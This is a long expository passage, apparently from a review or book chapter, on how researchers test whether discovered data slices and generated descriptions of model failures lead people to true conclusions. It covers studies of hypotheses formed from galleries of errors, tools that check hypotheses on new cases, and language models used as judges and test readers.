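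NPMI was again a poor guide, with almost no relation to how well the model's assignment of documents matched people's ratings. BERTopic did worst of three models on the Wikipedia articles, although the philosophy students had found its words clear. The difference in texts may explain this, but a topic can also have clear keywords and still contain documents that don't fit them. Similarly, a gallery of a slice's most typical images could mislead a reader about the rest of the slice.

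### Recognisable groups that are trivial or misunderstood

A group can be easy to recognise but uninformative. In *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation*, Bhatia, Lau and Baldwin (2017) deliberately built a topic model that produces such groups. It put words with similar meanings together, in topics such as "prohibited, forbid, prohibiting, prohibits". Most people would easily spot an unrelated word in one of these topics. The model's topics had the highest NPMI among the five models tested, on both a collection of news articles and a mixed collection of British texts.

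The researchers then used another test invented by Chang and colleagues, in which the intruder is a whole topic. People saw the beginning of a document with four topics, three that the model had assigned to it and one that it had not, and picked the one that didn't fit. With the artificial model, they were right 39% of the time for the news and 48% for the British texts, compared with 84% and 66% with a standard topic model. Guessing would give 25%. The artificial model's word lists were clear, but they gave people little information about what the documents were about.

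A slice can also be trivial because what its members share is unrelated to the model's errors. People would quickly pick out a bicycle from five red cars, even if the model made no more errors on red cars than on other cars. The intruder test doesn't include the outcome, so it can't show that a reader knows why the group is worth looking at.

People may also find the intruder by a feature that the algorithm did not use to form the group. Shi and Weninger illustrate their test with the titles "systems", "networking", "databases", "graphics" and "Alan Turing". Turing stands out because he is a person and the others are fields of computer science. A reader would pick him even if the algorithm had grouped the other four for a different reason, such as being pages on the same university website.

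Suppose an algorithm groups photographs of racing cars because they are blurred, and the outsider is a sharp photograph of a parked taxi. Everyone picks the taxi, so the slice gets a perfect score even though nobody has noticed the blur. The researchers could detect this by using a sharp photograph of a racing car as the outsider. If people can no longer find it, they were relying on the type of car.

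Experimenters can easily choose such an outsider for a planted subgroup, because they know which feature they built in. For a slice found in real data, they would first have to guess what its members share, and they can't tell from a high intruder score whether that guess is true.

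## Whether people draw true conclusions from a discovered group

An engineer looks at a slice to find out where her model fails. If the gallery is full of stop signs in the snow, she may conclude that the model does badly on snowy stop signs, and her company may send cars out to photograph more of them. Her conclusion is a hypothesis about all such photographs, but she has seen only 20, so she can describe those correctly and still be wrong about the rest.

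Researchers often tested slice discovery without checking whether users' conclusions were true. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues point out in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) that even a team that asked data scientists for hypotheses never checked whether those hypotheses were true. In their own study, they collected people's hypotheses and tested each one against the model. This check was still missing from the later study for *HiBug2* (2025), in which four practitioners used two methods to look for slices and then said which one they preferred, on criteria such as coherence and insight.

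### From 60 galleries to 180 hypotheses

Johnson and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a small image network designed in 2015, to identify which everyday objects a photograph contains. They studied five objects: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Every photograph in a gallery contained the same object, so every error meant the model had missed it.

For each object, they made four galleries of 20 photographs in each of three ways:

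- Domino groups photographs by their embeddings from CLIP, the network it also uses to match images with phrases. It picks the groups in which the model's answers differ most from the right ones.
- PlaneSpot uses the numbers in the tested model's own last layer, together with the model's confidence. It favours groups with both many errors and a high error rate.
- The third kind of gallery was a random sample of the model's errors, which is what an engineer would see if she simply scrolled through the mistakes.

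The readers were 15 computer-science students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or had worked in the field. Each read 12 of the 60 galleries, so three students read each gallery. They didn't know which method had produced it. They first saw 40 random photographs of the object, for context. Then they saw the gallery, with red borders around the photographs in which the model had missed the object. They wrote down one kind of photograph they thought the model did badly on, marked the photographs that fitted it, and rated how hard the gallery was to describe.

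The instruction to name a single kind came from a pilot study. Without that instruction, people often combined two ideas, such as giraffes in silhouette or giraffes with a striped animal.

### When a hypothesis counts as correct

Johnson and colleagues judged each hypothesis by its performance gap:

performance gap = accuracy on all photographs of the object − accuracy on the photographs that fit the hypothesis

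A student's hypothesis counted as correct if the model's detection rate was more than 20 percentage points lower for the group described than for all objects of that type. The model found 83% of all giraffes, for example. If it found only 55% of the giraffes that people were feeding, the gap would be 28 points, and the hypothesis "people feeding a giraffe" would be correct.

Measuring the gap exactly would mean checking every giraffe photograph for feeding, so the researchers took a sample. CLIP ranked the photographs by how well they matched the student's words, and the researchers went through the top 80 and kept the first matches, up to 40. They wrote rules for what counted as a match, consistent with the photographs the student had marked. For the feeding hypothesis, the photograph had to show a person, and either the person holding food or the giraffe with food in its mouth. While labelling,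 the researchers didn't know which kind of gallery had prompted the hypothesis or how often the model had failed on the photographs. They dropped 44 of the 180 hypotheses because they found fewer than 15 matching photographs for each.

CLIP tends to rank clear, typical views first, and these are usually easy for the model. The model found broccoli in 88% of the 100 photographs closest to the phrase "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all the broccoli photographs. The researchers therefore measured the gap from the first figure, so that the same bias would affect both numbers being compared.

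This choice can determine whether a hypothesis counts as correct. If the model found broccoli in 60% of the photographs that fitted a student's description, the gap would be 28 points by the researchers' method. It would be −2 points if measured from all broccoli photographs, and the student would be wrong.

### How many hypotheses were correct

The researchers repeated the analysis in two other ways. One measured the gap from all photographs of the object. The other did the same but also changed the search to favour photographs that fitted the hypothesis better than they fitted the object's plain name.

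| Source of the gallery | Correct, main method | Correct, measured from all photographs | Correct, with the changed search | Photographs that fitted, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% | 8.8 |

Domino came first in every analysis, and its advantage over random errors was always statistically significant, even when the researchers set the threshold anywhere from 10 to 40 points. PlaneSpot was not significantly better than random errors in any of the three analyses in the table. Domino's first place is therefore fairly secure, but the percentages varied widely, with 37%, 51% or 68% of all the hypotheses correct depending on the method of analysis.

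People can learn from a random gallery of errors because a group that causes many of the errors will appear in it often. If partly hidden giraffes make up a tenth of the photographs and half of the errors, a random gallery of 20 errors will contain about ten of them. Students may also have already known that hidden objects are harder to find. Nobody in the study wrote hypotheses from general knowledge alone, so it is unclear how much of Domino's 73% came from the slices.

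The researchers dropped about 17 of the 60 hypotheses for Domino and 9 of the 60 for random errors. Domino would still be ahead, though by much less, if all of its dropped hypotheses were false and all of those for random errors were true. Just over half of Domino's 60 hypotheses would then be correct, compared with 45% of the 60 for random errors.

A more serious concern is that the photographs used for checking came from the same test set that the algorithms had searched. The paper describes no step for removing photographs the student had already seen. Any overlap would make hypotheses look more accurate than they are, because errors were over-represented in the galleries. Overlap could also favour Domino, which uses CLIP to form its groups, because the researchers also used CLIP to find matching photographs.

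Individual verdicts are also uncertain. Suppose the model finds an object 80% of the time and only 15 photographs fit a hypothesis. If the true gap is 30 points, the measured gap will fall short of the threshold about 30% of the time. If it is 10 points, the measured gap will exceed the threshold about 13% of the time.

The results come from 15 students, each of whom contributed several hypotheses, and one small model. A radiologist reading slices of X-rays would know much more about the pictures, and might form better hypotheses or be quicker to see a familiar pattern that isn't there. The study is good evidence that slices can help people find a model's weaknesses, and that people who read them can easily form false beliefs.

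### Why a clear gallery can mislead

Students found the Domino and PlaneSpot galleries easier to describe than random errors, and their descriptions fitted more of the photographs. But among hypotheses from the two algorithms, the number of photographs that fitted a description was almost unrelated to whether it was correct, although researchers had often treated such coherence as a sign that a slice was useful. The rank correlation between that number and the performance gap was 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Of the hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from the two algorithms.

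With about 85 hypotheses, a true correlation of up to roughly 0.3 would still be compatible with the data, so coherence may be worth something. It is clearly a poor substitute for checking, though. Domino and PlaneSpot were equally coherent, and someone who compared them on coherence alone would have missed any difference in how often they led people to the truth. (The 24-point difference between them just missed statistical significance.)

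A coherent gallery can still mislead. In an invented example, a model misses 10% of stop signs overall and also misses 10% in snow (50 of the 500 snowy photographs in the test set), so snow makes no difference. An algorithm that looks for similar photographs with many errors picks out 20 of the snowy ones, including 16 of the 50 misses. The engineer sees 20 snowy scenes, 16 of them with red borders marking misses, and wrongly concludes that the model fails in snow.

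Everything she has seen is real, and people taking an intruder test would easily spot a summer photograph added to the gallery. But the performance gap for "stop signs in snow" is zero. Twenty snowy photographs picked at random would have included about two misses. The algorithm chose the gallery's other 14 or so misses because they were misses, and she has mistaken its selection for a property of snow. Johnson and colleagues expect this to happen often, since researchers design these algorithms to return groups with many errors.

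The engineer may still be close to the truth. Perhaps in all 16 misses the snow was stuck to the sign itself. Then "snow" would be too broad, and a hypothesis about covered signs would be correct. In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022), people found that a commercial Google system missed stop signs partly covered by snow. To find out whether her model has the same problem, she would need to compare the misses with snowy photographs that the model got right. The test set has 450 of those, but the gallery shows her four.

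Experts can run into the same difficulty when they build a group themselves. In *VISLIX* (2025), which presents a tool for inspecting slices, an expert suspected that snow was harming a car detector's performance. The expert searched for cars in snowy weather, then adjusted a slider so that the group included eight missed cars and five false alarms. The detector found 27% of the cars in this group, which works out to three of eleven. The expert concluded that snow cover and low visibility can affect the detector. That is plausible, but a group adjusted to include errors can't show how often the detector fails in snow.

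### When readers disagree

Three students looked at each of the 40 galleries from Domino and PlaneSpot. All three wrote equivalent hypotheses for 25% of the galleries, including one where they all wrote that the model did badly on broccoli on pizza. Only two of the three agreed for 45% of the galleries, and all three hypotheses were different for the remaining 30%.

These figures probably understate the disagreement. Two annotators judged whether each pair of hypotheses described the same photographs, and the researchers treated a pair as equivalent if either annotator thought so. The annotators differed on 22 of the 120 pairs.

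Students who disagreed could both have been right. A gallery might contain giraffes that are both far away and behind a fence, and the model might do badly on distant giraffes and on fenced ones. Each student also had to name one kind, so two who had noticed the same two patterns could have chosen different ones. But if a company asks one engineer to read each slice, its conclusion will depend on which engineer it asks. Johnson and colleagues suggest having a team discuss several possible conclusions about each slice.

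Some disagreements are about how specific a hypothesis should be. *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (2021) presents Deblinder, a tool that ten people used to form hypotheses about a model that detects glasses in photographs of faces. One of them wasn't sure whether to write that something obstructed the face or, more narrowly, that hair covered it. Another started with a broad hypothesis and planned to narrow it if new photographs didn't support it. That is a sensible way to choose, but it requires new photographs.

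### When the examples come from one collection

A description can also fail because the collection of examples was too narrow. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) examines the language model BERT. People often guess what one of its artificial neurons represents by reading the sentences that activate it most. This can make a neuron seem to represent a single, simple concept when it actually represents something far more complex. The researchers found the same illusion with combinations of neurons.

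This happens partly because any ordinary collection covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences. If a neuron responds to something complicated, a collection may contain only one simple kind of sentence that activates it. The reader then sees a clear pattern and can't tell that it holds only in that collection. For example, a neuron that responds to any number followed by a unit would seem to represent ingredients in a collection of recipes and distances in a collection of sports reports.

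The same problem can affect slices, even though the sentences that activate a neuron are not a model's errors. An engineer whose snowy photographs all come from one city could test her hypothesis about snow on new photographs from that city and find that it holds, even if the errors are due to the city's narrow streets. To draw a conclusion about snow in general, she needs snowy photographs from other places.

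### Testing a hypothesis on new cases

The Deblinder paper gives two reasons why failures alone can't confirm a hypothesis about what makes a model fail. First, they leave out the successes. Several failure reports might mention glasses with clear frames, even though the model does equally well on clear and dark frames. Second, the hypothesis may name the wrong cause. Everyone with clear frames in the failed photographs might also have been wearing their glasses low on the nose, which could be the real reason the model failed.

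The tool offers a test for each problem. The developer can estimate the performance gap by collecting more photographs of people with clear frames and measuring how often the model fails on them. Or she can take a photograph the model got wrong, darken the frames with editing software, and see whether the model now gets it right. The second test matters because a performance gap is only an association. "The model does badly on clear frames" could be correct by the 20-point standard even if the position of the glasses causes the failures. In that case, a company that collected more photographs of clear frames might not fix the problem.

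The study did not count how many of the ten people's hypotheses were true. There is indirect evidence that the common hypotheses were at least partly true, since retraining the model on photographs of clear glasses and covered faces generally improved it more than retraining on a similar number of other new photographs.

Gao and colleagues measured failure rates on new images. Their tool, AdaVision, lets a person type a description such as "stop sign", fetches matching images from a collection of five billion, and runs the model on them. The person marks the failures, the tool looks for more images like them, and the person can reword the description as they go. For six kinds of object, the researchers compared descriptions from AdaVision sessions with captions that Domino produced automatically. They fetched new images for each description and caption and counted how often two image classifiers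 failed on them.

| Description | Failures, ViT-H/14 (the stronger model) | Failures, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Just the object, such as "a photo of a broom" | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino's captions, two versions | 7.3% and 8.6% | 20.4% and 25.5% |
| Descriptions from AdaVision sessions | 28.5% | 56.9% |

One of Domino's captions clearly described a woman sitting on a chair and holding a broom, but ViT-H/14 failed on only 10% of new images that matched it. The average failure rate for AdaVision's descriptions was nearly three times as high. AdaVision's descriptions also predicted failures on images from a different source. ViT-H/14 failed on about 23% of matching images from a Google search, compared with 27% of those from the original collection.

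The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of letting people revise their hypotheses. AdaVision's users could search five billion images, while Domino had only a standard test set on which the models already made few errors. One of the researchers also ran some of the AdaVision sessions. Still, the failure rates on new images show that people can find real weaknesses when they can test and reword a description as they go. Some students in the study by Johnson and colleagues asked for this, including one who wanted to retrieve other images while writing, to see how good the hypothesis was.

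The table also shows that whether a caption counts as correct depends on the standard. ViT-H/14 failed about six times as often on images that matched Domino's captions as on plain photographs of the object, but the difference was only 6 or 7 points. A typical caption would therefore be false by the 20-point standard. An engineer might reasonably care about the ratio instead when a model is nearly always right.

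Checking a hypothesis against a whole dataset used to take many hours of human work. In *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), three experts defined 42 kinds of error in photographs, and annotators spent 1,500 hours finding the cases that fitted and correcting their outlines, or about 36 hours per hypothesis. Language models can now do much of this work. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents SemSlicer, which turns a hypothesis into a yes-or-no question and has a language model answer it for every text in a dataset. For 6,000 texts, this took about 14 minutes and cost less than $2, compared with an estimated $432 for paid annotators.

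The researchers tried SemSlicer on 26 groups with known members. The model being tested did significantly worse than average on seven of them. SemSlicer identified all seven and raised one false alarm, although its labelling model was much weaker than those available now and often put texts in the wrong group. One of the seven was online comments that mention women. A model that detects toxic comments correctly classified 87% of these and 93.5% of all comments, a gap of 6 points. The hypothesis that the model does worse on comments that mention women is therefore true by a test of statistical significance but false by the 20-point standard.

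One researcher using SemSlicer also found a reason to change a hypothesis. The researcher had asked for texts about gender, but many of the results only contained words like "she". Reading them made the researcher realise that the relevant texts were those about imbalances of power. The first description didn't match what the researcher meant. An engineer should therefore read some of the matching cases before looking at the failure rate.

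If someone tests many hypotheses, some will seem to hold by chance. Repantis, Gawde and Singh address this in *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), which tests Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic language model. They split the test questions in two. On the first half, they compared the model's error rates on questions with and without each property from a list, such as being long. They then shuffled the properties among the questions to see how large a difference chance could produce. If a property's difference stood out from the shuffled ones, they tested it again on the second half, where the difference had to be in the same direction and at least 10 points.

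In an experiment where the model had to look up codes in linked tables, it was wrong 65% of the time when the answer needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% of the time otherwise. This obvious pattern easily passed, with a difference of 67 points in the first half of the questions and 48 in the second. On samples from two public tests of language models, an existing slice-finding method called SliceLine returned groups with high error rates, but none of the properties Repantis and colleagues had listed passed even the first stage.

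The model may still have had weak spots there, because the two samples contained only 150 and 115 questions. In simulations of the same size, the procedure confirmed a real difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be about 37 points with the larger sample, and about 47 with the smaller, to be confirmed in about 80% of simulations.

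## Descriptions written by language models, and language models as test readers

An engineer who studies a slice forms a one-sentence hypothesis about where her model fails. A language model can write such hypotheses for thousands of slices, working from the members of each. These hypotheses need the same checks as a person's, and researchers increasingly use language models for the checking too.

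### How a model turns a group into a sentence

The simplest method is to give a language model the members of a group and ask for a summary. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, point out two problems with this. A group may have thousands of members, so something has to determine which ones the model reads, and a summary of the members may also fit plenty of cases outside the group. Their own procedure shows the model some outsiders too, and then looks for cases that the description handles badly. For photographs, it works from captions:

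1. Give the language model the captions of 15 random members and 5 random outsiders, and ask for a description that tells them apart.
2. Convert the description into an embedding and compare it with the embeddings of the photographs. Find the outsider most similar to the description and the member least similar to it.
3. Add these two cases to the examples and have the model write a new description.
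4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds.

In one example, the group consists of photographs of highways at night with no cars. The first description included the highway, the night and the weather but not the absence of cars, because captions describe only what a photograph contains. The search then found one photograph from outside the group, showing a city street at night with a lot of cars, and one from inside it, captioned "highway during the night with clear weather". With these added, the model's next description contrasted clear highways with busy city streets. After one more round, the model produced a description of driving on a "clear and uncongested highway" at night in various weather conditions.

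The last version is better than the first, but a reader could still include a highway with three cars on it, since that is uncongested too. The example also shows a weakness in the second step, which looks for low similarity without checking whether the description is false. The member it found already fitted the first description, so the outsider probably accounts for most of the improvement.

Reading outsiders as well as members can make the model's descriptions more specific. For photographs that all contained an apple, the model wrote "fruit" when it read only members and "apple" when it also read outsiders and had five rounds of revision. Over a larger set of objects, the gain was small. Descriptions scored 65 without outsiders, 67 with them and 68 after ten rounds, each give or take about 3 points, where 100 means the description has the same meaning as the object's name. A program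 calculated these scores, and nobody tried to use the descriptions.

Contrasting members with outsiders is still common. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, use it to explain what predicts an outcome, such as whether people click on a headline. They train a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that represents each text by a few active features out of many, and keep the features that predict the outcome. A language model then describes each feature by comparing texts in which it is strongly active with texts in which it is weakly active. The weakly active texts resemble the strongly active ones more than inactive texts do, so the model has to find a more precise difference. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) builds on this method and describes the same contrasting step,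 with inactive texts as the outsiders.

When the group is a slice, the sentence may correctly describe which cases belong but mislead a reader about why the tested model fails on them. Konforti and colleagues object to descriptions from a separate language model because that model has no access to how the tested model reached its answers. It can also add its own biases. The objection is a good reason not to read the sentence as an explanation, but it doesn't count against using the sentence to find more cases of the same kind.

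### Testing the sentence on people who have not seen the group

To test a generated description, researchers can give it to people who have never seen the group and ask them to sort a mixture of members and outsiders. The cases should also be new to the language model, or the description may fit only the examples it was written from. Researchers can then compare the sorting with true membership using precision, the share of cases placed in the group that are members, and recall, the share of all members in the mixture that people placed in the group.

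Suppose a model describes the hospital subgroup as "older patients living alone who go home just before the weekend". People who use this description to classify the 10,000 stays pick out 400, of which 360 belong to the subgroup. They miss 40 members and wrongly include 40 other stays, so precision and recall are both 0.9.

These mistakes can also weaken the finding. The readmission rate is 30% in the true subgroup and 11.25% among all other stays, a difference of 18.75 percentage points. Movva and colleagues proved a limit on how much of such a difference an imperfect description can lose:

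largest possible loss = (1 − the lower of precision and recall) ÷ (share of cases outside the group)

If the true group and the group people pick out differ in size, the formula uses the larger group. Here the loss is at most 0.1 ÷ 0.96, or about 10.4 points, which leaves a difference of at least 8.3 points. That worst case would occur if all 40 missed patients had been readmitted and none of the 40 added patients had. If the misplaced patients were typical of the groups they came from, the difference would still be about 17 points.

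Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, used pairs of texts to test generated descriptions on people. Crowdworkers saw one text from inside a group and one from outside, and chose the one that fitted the description better, so guessing would be right half the time. The groups were ten clusters of Wikipedia sentences. For each cluster, one of the researchers read 20 of its sentences and wrote a description, and a system based on GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, proposed five. Crowdworkers picked the right text 80% of the time with the system's descriptions and 77% with the researcher's.

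The comparison favours the system, because the researcher chose the best of its five descriptions for each cluster before the crowdworkers saw it. The 80% therefore reflects the researcher's judgement as well as the model's. A three-point lead is also weak evidence with only ten clusters and one human writer. But the result shows that by 2022 a language model could propose descriptions that crowdworkers could use about as well as an expert's, and models have become far more capable since.

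For 54 pairs of text collections, the same researchers also rated how closely the best of five generated descriptions matched the label people had given the collection. The best system produced a match or near match for 76% of the pairs, compared with 7% for a smaller GPT-3 model with no extra training and no step to check its suggestions.

One of the labels turned out to be misleading. Researchers had used a well-known dataset to test whether models can tell subjective from objective sentences, but the system described one half as quotes from film reviews and the other as plot summaries. Zhong and colleagues checked the paper that introduced the dataset and found that the sentences came from those two sources. A test that only compares descriptions with labels would have marked the better description wrong, whereas people using it to sort new sentences could have shown that it worked.

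In a follow-up, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, replaced the pairs with single texts. Three crowdworkers say how certain they are that a description is true of a text, and their average counts as its rating. The score is then:

validity = average rating of texts in collection A − average rating of texts in collection B

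This is Chang and McKeown's label score, but with degrees of certainty instead of yes-or-no answers. The system writes its descriptions from one half of each collection, and people judge them on the other half.

A description can have perfect validity and still be useless. If A contains high-scoring student essays and B low-scoring ones, "achieves higher scores" is true of everything in A and nothing in B, but a teacher who wants to know how the writing differs learns nothing from it. The researchers therefore also rate how relevant each description is to the user's goal. Movva and colleagues noticed the same problem in a rival method, which predicted restaurant ratings well with descriptions such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience". The equivalent for a slice would be "photographs that the model gets wrong".

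In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva and colleagues had three researchers rate 30 of the paper's descriptions that predicted headline clicks or the party of a speaker in the US Congress. A majority found 29 of them interpretable and 24 helpful. These ratings are opinions, and earlier experiments found that people can rate an explanation highly without being able to use it. The researchers only rated the descriptions, and a language model, GPT-4o-mini, did the sorting.

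That sorting shows how much results can depend on the choice of test. In one experiment, the researchers marked Wikipedia articles from five categories so that the correct answer was known, then checked whether the method recovered those categories. One language model compared the wording of each description with the category's name, and another used the description to sort articles. The sorting score, F1, combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1.

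| Planted category | Generated description | Wording match | Sorting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes of *The Simpsons* | Episodes of *The Simpsons* | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| Atlantic tropical cyclones | Hurricanes or tropical storms | 1.0 | 0.52 |
| Roads in the north-eastern United States | A New York State Route | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Performers, groups and composers | A rock band or musical act | 0.5 | 0.39 |
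| Battles and conflicts since 1800 | A historical battle | 0.5 | 0.36 |

"Hurricanes or tropical storms" got full marks for wording, but people who used it would include Pacific storms. "A New York State Route" looks too narrow, yet it sorted articles better, presumably because many of the category's articles were about roads in New York. The last column matters more to anyone who needs to use a description on new cases.

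### Whether generated descriptions recover known failures

Matching against known answers is nevertheless the only practical test in some settings. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) used it to compare four ways of generating descriptions. They wanted to know why people made no better decisions after Mozannar and colleagues tried to teach them a language model's weaknesses. One possible reason was that the descriptions were poor.

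The researchers used 4,900 school mathematics problems, each labeled with the skill it requires, and a set of multiple-choice questions labeled by subject. A label counted as a known failure pattern if the tested model got at least a third of the questions with that label wrong. The tested models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and three versions of Claude 3, all from before 2025. Each combination of model and question set had between one and seven known patterns.

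GPT-4o then described the failures by each method, without seeing the labels. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, compared every description with every known pattern and scored the match from 1 (none) to 5 (perfect). Each known pattern received the score of its best match, and the researchers call the average of these scores "recall". This differs from recall in a sorting test, since nobody sorts any questions.

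| Method | What GPT-4o read | Average score | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | All the failures together | 3.6 | 2.17 to 4.47 |
| The 2023 method of Zhong and colleagues | Samples of failures and successes | 3.0 | 1.33 to 3.43 |
| The method of Mozannar and colleagues | One cluster at a time, with outsiders | 2.9 | 2.40 to 3.25 |
| Mapper graphs, another clustering method | The failures in one cluster at a time | 3.2 | 1.67 to 4.53 |

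The averages cover the runs in which GPT-4o read only the questions. The ranges also include runs in which it read the tested model's reasoning. Reading the reasoning sometimes made the descriptions better and sometimes worse.

Direct prompting often scored close to 4, while the method of Mozannar and colleagues never exceeded 3.25. Stringham and colleagues read the descriptions themselves and judged that those scoring 4 usually describe a pattern in enough detail to teach, but that those scoring 3 often leave out something essential. For example, "requires understanding of biological or biochemical mechanisms" scored 3 for virology, although it would fit questions from most of biology. No method scored 4 for virology. Poor descriptions are therefore a plausible reason why the teaching failed, though the experiment didn't test the descriptions that people had been taught.

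Surprisingly, the method with no outsiders did best on average. Perhaps reading all the failures together helped more than contrasting them with a few successes. The scoring may also favour this method, because it rewards naming the right topic but doesn't measure whether the description excludes other questions, which is the purpose of showing outsiders. A vague description can also get credit several times, as when "Requires addition of fractions" scored 3 against three different skills, while a description of a real weakness that cuts across the labels gets none. The experiment is good evidence that these methods often miss known patterns or describe them vaguely, but weaker evidence about which method writes the most usable descriptions.

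### Language models as judges and readers

The scores in this experiment depend on o3-mini's judgement. To check it, Stringham and colleagues also had a person score descriptions and calculated weighted kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement with a maximum of 1. Kappa was 0.838 when large disagreements counted much more heavily than small ones, and 0.744 when disagreements counted in proportion to their size.

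The agreement is high, but it comes from one person and only from descriptions written by direct prompting. The main conclusion is a comparison between methods, and descriptions from the other three methods may be harder to score consistently. For instance, the method of Mozannar and colleagues produced longer sentences that said what a group was "distinct from". A second person and a sample from each method would have made the check much stronger.

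Comparing two descriptions is also a much narrower job than standing in for a reader. *ProxAnn* gave language models the same full task as its human participants, from naming a group to rating how well new documents fitted the name. To test whether a model could replace one of the people, Hoyle and colleagues left out one person at a time and checked whether that person's ratings or the model's were closer to everyone else's.

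For five of the six models, the chance that the model did at least as well as a randomly chosen person was between 52% and 57% for Wikipedia articles, and between 61% and 67% for summaries of US congressional bills. For the sixth, Llama 3.1 8B, the chances were 22% and 30%. A Qwen model of the same size was among the other five, so researchers have to check the particular model they plan to use.

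Several things made this test easier to pass. The models did better on the bills, where people agreed least with one another, and matching a typical person is not hard when people differ that much. Each model's rating was also an average over five runs, while each person rated a document once. An average avoids extreme answers, so it tends to be closer to what other people say. Because each person rated only seven documents, the researchers also had to combine different people's answers into composite participants to have enough data for the test.

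The models were less successful at telling good groups from bad ones, which is what a developer would want them for. Their rankings of the groups mostly correlated with people's rankings at between 0.2 and 0.5. One person's ranking correlated no better with the other people's (0.09 to 0.41). A good model can therefore replace the automated score NPMI, which did worse, and perhaps one crowdworker, though a single crowdworker does not judge groups reliably.

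Researchers who study the inside of language models have gone furthest in replacing people with language models, because they have far more groups to describe. A sparse autoencoder can split a model's internal activity into millions of features, each active on only some texts. In a typical evaluation, one language model writes a sentence describing a feature, and another uses only that sentence to predict whether the feature will be active on new texts. This is the sorting test with a model as the reader. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents software that automates both steps and introduces five new ways to score the sentences.

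A low score can be hard to interpret because the sentence may be bad, the second model may have misapplied it, or the feature may not correspond to anything a sentence could express. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* therefore adapts tests that need no sentence, such as the intruder test, and compares the results with people's. A researcher could test a subgroup both with and without the sentence. If readers can tell members from outsiders by looking at examples but not by reading the sentence, the problem is the sentence.

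### What a model reader can and cannot replace

The strongest argument for using models as readers is cost. The research institute EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million such features in the older model GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier automated methods. It also found that the models' descriptions were similar to people's. In their 2022 study, Zhong and colleagues paid crowdworkers four cents per judgement of whether a text fitted a description. At that price, ten judgements for each of the 1.5 million features would cost $600,000.

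Language models are cheap enough as test readers that, even in a small study, researchers can test descriptions they expect to discard. Few researchers would pay people to do this. To describe 20 features, Movva and colleagues generate three candidate sentences for each, test every candidate on 200 texts and keep the best. That takes 12,000 judgements, which would cost $480 if people made them at four cents each. Their whole analysis of speeches in Congress cost $1.29.

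Prouteau and colleagues point out that human participants are hard to find, especially when a task requires expert knowledge. A study with model readers is also easier to repeat, at least if the researchers publish their instructions and use a model that anyone can download. A second group of crowdworkers will differ from the first, and some of them may not be paying attention.

The strongest argument against replacing human test readers with language models is that the models have more knowledge than many of those readers. Of the descriptions of abstract algebra failures that Stringham and colleagues list, the best mentions "field extensions, eigenvectors, or cyclic groups". A model can easily recognise a question about cyclic groups, but this description, which scored 4 out of 5, would not tell someone who never studied algebra which questions to keep away from the AI. Hoyle and colleagues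 suspect a milder form of this problem in *ProxAnn*, where models may have given overly specific names to groups of Wikipedia articles because of their greater knowledge of the subjects.

Model readers also can't show how people go wrong. The students who read decision lists tended to forget the exceptions created by "else", and some people who read "A and B" include everything that is either A or B. Researchers found these misreadings by studying people. If a model applied every rule correctly, they couldn't learn from it that a nurse might misapply one, and a model that makes mistakes may make different ones from people. In 2022, the model that Zhong and colleagues used to check descriptions couldn't reliably tell whether a message contained a web link, which almost anyone can see.

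Using a language model as a test reader also fails to show how much people disagree. Hoyle and colleagues acknowledge that their method imitates a single reader, but one of the best signs of a bad group is that several readers interpret it differently. Running the same model five times shows how much its own answers vary, which may be unrelated to how much people's answers vary. One partial remedy is to train the model on people's answers. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues trained a small model this way to imitate crowdworkers' judgements. Such a model learns to answer like the average crowdworker, which may still be a poor guide to how nurses would answer.

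Language models are more useful as test readers for rejecting descriptions than for approving them. If a capable model can't use a description to tell which new patients belong to the subgroup, the description is probably too vague for nurses too, and the researcher can discard it without taking up their time. A description that lets the model sort every patient correctly contains enough information for a well-informed reader, but the researcher still has to test whether nurses can use it.

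## Whether people act better once they know the subgroups

Suppose the nurses pass every test on the hospital rule, "aged 70 or over AND discharged on a Friday AND lives alone". The hospital gains nothing unless they also treat some patients differently and those patients do better as a result. For that, a nurse has to get through four steps:

- **Remember:** recall the rule, or have it in front of her.
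- **Recognise:** notice that the woman of 82 she is discharging fits it.
- **Judge:** work out what the rule implies for this patient, such as a follow-up call.
- **Do better:** take an action that works better than what she would otherwise have done.

If each step succeeds four times out of five, independently of the others, all four succeed only about 41% of the time.

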